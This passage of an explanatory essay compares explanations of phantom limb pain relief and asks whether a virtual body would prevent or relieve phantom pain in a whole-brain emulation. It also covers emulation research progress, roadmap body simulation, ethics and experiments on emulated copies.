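All five explanations are about the brain, but some of the pain may start in the cut nerves. A neuroma in the residual limb can send signals along nerve fibres that once came from the hand, and the brain then registers them as pain in the hand. Ortiz-Catalan classes this as a separate condition from phantom limb pain, but a patient may not be able to tell the difference, and most trials do not separate the two. If nerve signals drive the pain, seeing a healthy limb can't stop the signals and can at most change how strongly the brain responds to them. These patients might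 get partial relief that fades after treatment, and a trial that included many of them could miss a real benefit in other patients. Removing neuromas has had limited success against phantom limb pain, which suggests that they are not the only cause. Nerve signals could still be important, though, because a nerve that surgeons cut again can form a new neuroma.

### The explanations compared

The table lists the most relevant evidence for and against each explanation.

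| Explanation | What a treatment must contain | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the brain's map | Sight, movement or touch that stimulates the missing limb's area | Pain fell as the map moved towards normal in Foell and colleagues' study, which had no control group | Hand and lip areas stayed stable after amputation in the three people Schone and colleagues scanned |
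| Matching sight to intended movement | A visible limb that moves when the patient tries to move | Pain rose in many control patients in the small American mirror trials | An open mirror has only a small and uncertain advantage over a covered one |
| Ownership of the seen limb | A realistic limb in the place where the patient feels the phantom | Mirror therapy helped less when the phantom was telescoped | Pain fell in Thøgersen and colleagues' study without any increase in the feeling that the virtual hand was part of the body |
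| Use of the limb's circuits (stochastic entanglement) | Repeated attempts to move the missing limb | Adding phantom exercises improved the results of mirror therapy, but also added treatment time | Execution was no better than imagery in Lendaro and colleagues' trial |
| Attention and expectation | An absorbing treatment that patients believe in | Equally credible treatments gave similar relief | The order of the stages mattered in complex regional pain syndrome, although the exercises were the same |

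## Would a virtual body relieve an emulation's phantom pain?

A whole-brain emulation running without a body would receive no signals from limbs, skin, muscles or gut. If it could feel pain, it might feel it in a body it did not have, and a virtual body seems an obvious remedy. Nobody can test this yet, because no emulation of a human brain exists, but we can work out how much of the evidence from amputees would apply to emulations.

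### What an emulation is, and how far the work has come

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the report's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour.

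*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Similarly, a model trained on an amputee's diary might produce complaints of a burning phantom hand only because the diary contained them. An emulation of the amputee would complain because its simulated neurons were doing what the amputee's neurons had done. That is a better reason to take the complaint seriously, though it doesn't prove that the emulation feels anything. The argument below assumes that it does.

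Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. They have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a worm (*C. elegans*) and for the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

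A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Most connectomes include little about the molecules that set each connection's strength, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Models mostly omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. These include endorphins, which dampen pain, so omitting them would be a serious gap in a study of pain. The Allen Institute thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

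The best-known attempt to give an emulated brain a body comes from the startup Eon Systems. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a virtual fruit fly that stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Its brain model has about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon claims that this model receives signals from the virtual senses and sends commands to a body in a physics simulation. But according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code only for the brain model, which was not new. It had not published code for the new part, the link between the model and the body.

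That link appears crude. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, a Mexican press report, explains that the original scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons to the muscles. Instead, the system connects brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. The simulated brain also can't change its connections, so the fly can't form long-term memories. Such a brain model could not develop lasting pain through learning either.

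Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how his team connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly because the trained network had learned to produce the walking.

In September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One fly had trained on a single music track and made little use of visual input. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious.

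### The body in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom propose three linked programs. A brain emulator runs the neurons, a body simulator turns their motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, and an environment simulator supplies a world for the body to touch, see and hear. They think a brain could run briefly without a body, but they consider a body important for longer periods, citing evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. A neuroscientist writing for Daily Maverick (2025) notes that sensory deprivation counts as a form of torture and concludes that an uploaded mind would need exceptionally accurate simulated senses.

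The roadmap separates an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough information to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels almost or exactly like the original. An adequate body might have only sight and sound. A convincing one would need much more:

- For touch, the software would calculate the forces on the skin whenever the body met an object, perhaps a thousand or more times a second.
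- For the sense of position, simulated sensors in the muscles and tendons would report how far each was stretched.
- For pain, simulated receptors would respond to excessive force or heat. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that pain from inflammation might be unnecessary.
- For hunger, thirst and tiredness, the software would model some of the hormones and nutrients that reach the brain.

They estimate that all this would take a small fraction of the computing power the brain needs. Sandberg later told Gizmodo that programmers could leave out a good deal, including the spleen, but that omissions might change how emotions feel, since fear without a fluttering stomach would be a different experience.

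The spinal cord contains learned circuits for standing and walking, which a scan of only the brain would miss. Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain and a generic spinal cord might eventually adapt to each other, but that the emulation could be essentially paralysed for months of subjective time. Scanning the person's own cord would add very little work, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

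### The argument for a virtual body

Writers on emulation have discussed phantom limbs without proposing a virtual body as a remedy for phantom pain. In the Gizmodo interview, Sandberg calls learning to use an extra pair of virtual arms "a kind of inverse phantom limb problem", because the brain would have a limb it had never learned to represent. Heft (2023), in *Virtual Embodiment*, extends the idea of a phantom limb to a whole "phantom body". He draws on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that a phantom persists because the person's surroundings still call for the missing limb, as when a can is within reach on a desk. Heft argues that a virtual world would call for a body in the same way. But he doesn't discuss pain, and he deliberately leaves out the question of what kind of body the emulated brain came from.

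Since nobody seems to have defended the remedy in print, the argument for it has to be a reconstruction:

1. An emulation without bodily input resembles a person with deafferentation, who has lost the nerve signals from part of the body.
2. A person with deafferentation may have phantom pain.
3. Seeing a virtual body relieves that pain.
4. So a virtual body would relieve an emulation's phantom pain.

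### How far an emulation resembles an amputee

How closely an emulation would resemble an amputee depends on what its programmers feed into the brain model along nerve fibres that no longer connect to a body. They could set these inputs to zero, to a steady background rate or to random noise, or they could replay signals recorded from a living person. Each would be a different kind of deafferentation, and nobody knows which would cause pain.

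In amputees, some of the pain may come from the cut nerves. An emulation of the brain alone would have no such nerves, so setting its inputs to zero would remove that cause, though filling those inputs with badly chosen noise might reintroduce it.

The human experiment closest to a sudden loss of input is the nerve-block study by Ortiz-Catalan's group, in which one of 14 people reported phantom limb pain. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from less than 1% to about 34%. An emulation might also run for years, giving pain much longer to develop than during a nerve block.

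How closely an emulation would resemble an amputee depends a lot on whose brain was scanned. If the person already had phantom limb pain, a faithful scan would copy whatever brain changes sustained it, and the emulation would start out much like an amputee. An emulation of someone with a healthy body would start without those changes. The resemblance is therefore plausible for emulations of amputees and uncertain for the rest.

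### Whether the loss would hurt

More than half of amputees have phantom limb pain, so deafferented people can clearly have it, but this doesn't show that losing sensory input is enough to cause it. Amputation also injures tissue, and it often follows a long period of pain, which is linked to phantom limb pain. An emulation of a healthy volunteer would have no history of such injury or pain.

But the first people to become emulations might not be healthy volunteers. Mapping a brain's connections destroys the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe researchers doing it after death. People near the end of life would have the least to lose by agreeing, and many would have been in pain. Their emulations might be at higher risk of phantom pain than the nerve-block study suggests.

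### Whether seeing a body relieves the pain

This is the weakest premise, because trials in amputees have not shown that seeing a limb, real or virtual, is what relieves the pain.

Whether a virtual body would help an emulation depends on what causes the relief. If relief comes from matching sight to intention, a virtual body should help as long as it moves when the emulation tries to move. If it comes from using the missing limb's circuits, the emulation might get the same benefit from imagining movements, without a virtual body. If it comes from attention and expectation, a virtual body would help only while it held the emulation's attention or the emulation expected it to help, and a body that is always there is unlikely to hold attention for long.

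The brain's map of the body seems to survive amputation, so it may not need to be restored. If the map also survives the loss of a whole body, an emulation that had run without one for years would still have an area of its brain that represents each limb.

### Differences between the trials and the remedy

Even if seeing a virtual limb does relieve amputees' pain, it could work better or worse for an emulation because an emulation's situation would differ from theirs.

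| | Amputees in the trials | Emulation | Effect on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Usually one limb | The whole body | Unclear. The loss is much greater, but a complete virtual body would not have to blend in with a real one |
| What still works | Usually an intact limb, and the senses | Nothing until someone builds it | Hurts. There is no limb to reflect, and a picture is useless without simulated sight |
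| Nerve input | Continues from the residual limb | Only what programmers supply | Helps if the signals are normal, hurts if they are wrong |
| Control of the virtual limb | The intact limb, muscle signals or brain signals | The emulation's own motor commands | Helps if the spinal cord works, hurts if it does not |
| Time with the virtual limb | Sessions of minutes, or at most about two hours | Permanent | Probably helps, but nobody has tested it |

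In a typical trial, patients spend seven hours at the mirror over four weeks. An emulation that was awake for 16 hours a day would spend 448 hours with its virtual body in the same period, 64 times as long. The extra time should help if relief fades because treatment stops. But it is unclear whether more treatment brings more relief, and too much practice might aggravate the pain.

A virtual body could cause phantom pain or make it worse if the emulation couldn't control it. A body simulator would receive motor commands directly instead of inferring them from muscle or brain signals, which should make control far more precise. But if nobody had scanned the spinal cord, the emulation might see a complete body and be unable to move it for months. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran blamed a similar mismatch for frozen phantoms.

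A trained network between brain and body, like the one in Tuthill's sphinx, would restore movement, but it could make the body walk smoothly even if much of what the emulation was trying to do had no effect. The emulation might then feel that its legs were moving by themselves, though its walk would look healthy to an observer.

Virtual walking is a closer comparison than mirror therapy because it has been tested in people with spinal cord injuries, who may have lost feeling in half the body. Small studies have reported some pain relief when these people watched virtual legs walk in place of their own. But they still have their other senses and a partly working body, and their pain comes from damage to the spinal cord.

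### A picture of a body and a working body

A "virtual body" could be just a picture, which the emulation sees where its body should be, or the full simulation described in the roadmap, which also sends back touch, position, temperature and signals from inside the body. Trials in amputees have tested little more than the picture, though some mirror programmes included touch and handling exercises. No trial supplied the nerve signals that the missing limb would have sent.

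The argument for the full simulation is that if missing signals cause the pain, supplying them should prevent it. An emulation whose every nerve fibre carried normal signals would no longer be deafferented, so it would be more like someone whose limb had grown back than like an amputee looking in a mirror. This is a better argument than the one about seeing a body, and it would still hold if mirror therapy turned out to be a placebo.

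The argument best supports prevention. Once pain is established, restoring the signals might not end it, because the changes that sustain the pain could outlast the original cause. On Ortiz-Catalan's hypothesis, for example, the links between the limb's circuits and the pain network would weaken only gradually, as the emulation used its limbs. An engineer who accepted this argument would connect the virtual body before first running the brain.

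A full simulation can also cause new pain. If its position signals were wrong, the emulation might feel a knee bending backwards. This could hurt, just as seeing a bent phantom thumb hurt one patient in the 1996 experiment. The emulation probably wouldn't notice some errors. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people miss 20% changes in the length of objects when they aren't paying attention, and 3% changes when they are. But people may be less tolerant of changes to their own limbs.

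### Changing the pain signals or stopping the program

Software offers other ways to deal with pain. Sandberg has proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice, according to another Gizmodo article. The roadmap also mentions simulated drugs and brain stimulation, and suggests that programmers could build virtual brain–computer interfaces with no risk of side effects.

Simulating existing drugs probably wouldn't relieve an emulation's phantom pain much, because the usual drugs do little for amputees and a faithful emulation should respond to a simulated drug as the original brain would have responded to the real one. Simulated magnetic stimulation might be a better choice, since the real treatment has worked better than a sham.

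Programmers could also do things that no drug can, such as silencing only a chosen set of neurons. It would be hard to know which neurons to silence, because nobody has found a single source of phantom limb pain in the brain, and the circuits involved may also help the emulation to move, learn or feel emotion. A virtual body would be a gentler first step because it changes only the brain's sensory input.

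Pausing the emulation would stop the pain at once, assuming that a stopped program feels nothing. It wouldn't treat the pain, because the emulation would restart in the same state, but it would give engineers time to build or repair a body without making the emulation wait in pain. They could also restore a copy saved before the pain began, but the emulation would lose everything it had experienced since then. BioEdge raises the related worry of whether repeatedly deleting copies respects the dignity of the emulated being.

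### What anyone would owe an emulation in pain

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. According to BioEdge, he advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him arguing that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail expresses the same cruel impulse.

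On this principle, people running a human emulation should respond to its report of phantom pain as they would to an amputee's, even if they haven't settled whether software can feel. The principle also supports supplying a virtual body from the start, although the evidence that it would prevent pain is weak. Simulating a body takes much less computation than simulating the brain, and the emulation would need one anyway to avoid sensory deprivation.

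### Experiments on copies

Researchers could do an experiment with emulations that is impossible with people. They could save an emulation's state, start several copies from it, and give only some of them a virtual body. All the copies would begin with the same pain, memories, personality and medical history, so the groups could not differ by chance at the start, as the groups in several of the trials did.

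The copies would still drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that noise and chaotic dynamics can make emulations behave differently from one another. But this variation might be much smaller than the variation between people. An ordinary trial needs about 98 people per group to detect a 10-point difference, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. If copies of one emulation had a standard deviation of only 5 points, an invented figure, the same formula would give

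copies per group = 2 × 7.84 × 5² ÷ 10² = 3.9.

Four copies per group would be enough, or a few more because the formula is rough for such small groups. The experiment would show only whether the virtual body helped that one person. To learn whether it helps people in general, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with emulations of many people.

#### Why expectation would remain

The copies would also start with identical beliefs, but expectation would still have an effect, because each copy would soon look down and see either a body or nothing. If they all remembered reading that a virtual body relieves phantom pain, those with a body would expect relief and those without one would not. Patients given an open or a covered mirror can likewise tell which group they are in and form different expectations.

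Researchers could measure the effect of expectation instead of trying to remove it. They could start four groups of copies, two with a body and two without. In each pair, they would tell one group that its situation should relieve the pain and tell the other that its situation should make no difference. Comparing groups told the same thing would show the effect of the body, and comparing groups in the same situation would show the effect of what they were told. This would involve deceiving some of the copies, as Oatway and colleagues deceive participants in their trial of sensory training.

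A better sham might be a body that moves but that the emulation can't control. Sandberg and Bostrom note that researchers could record sensory data and replay it to different versions of the same emulation. One copy could control its body while another, with no control, received a recording of everything the first had seen and felt, so that both had equally rich sensations.

If the copies were identical and the software had no random element, the second copy would try to make the same movements as the first at the same moments, so the recording would match its intentions and the two would have the same experience. Researchers would first have to make the copies diverge, for example by giving them different tasks. The second copy might then notice that its body wasn't moving as it intended, which could itself be distressing.

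#### The untreated copy

An untreated patient in an ordinary trial would have had the pain anyway, but an untreated copy would exist only because researchers had started it. If it suffered, they would have created that suffering in order to measure it. Four copies left without a body for four weeks could together experience 112 days of pain that nobody would otherwise have felt.

The original person might agree to this beforehand, and every copy would remember agreeing. But only some copies would get a virtual body, and a copy in severe pain might want to withdraw. Researchers could promise to pause any copy that asked, or whose pain passed a set limit. Ignoring the paused copies' scores would make the untreated group look better than it was, so researchers would have to count each pause as a bad outcome.

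Researchers could avoid leaving any copy untreated by giving every copy a virtual body and varying which senses it supplies. Some copies would only see their bodies, while others would also feel touch and position. If sight alone gave as much relief, treating the pain wouldn't require touch or position signals, though the emulation might want them for other reasons.
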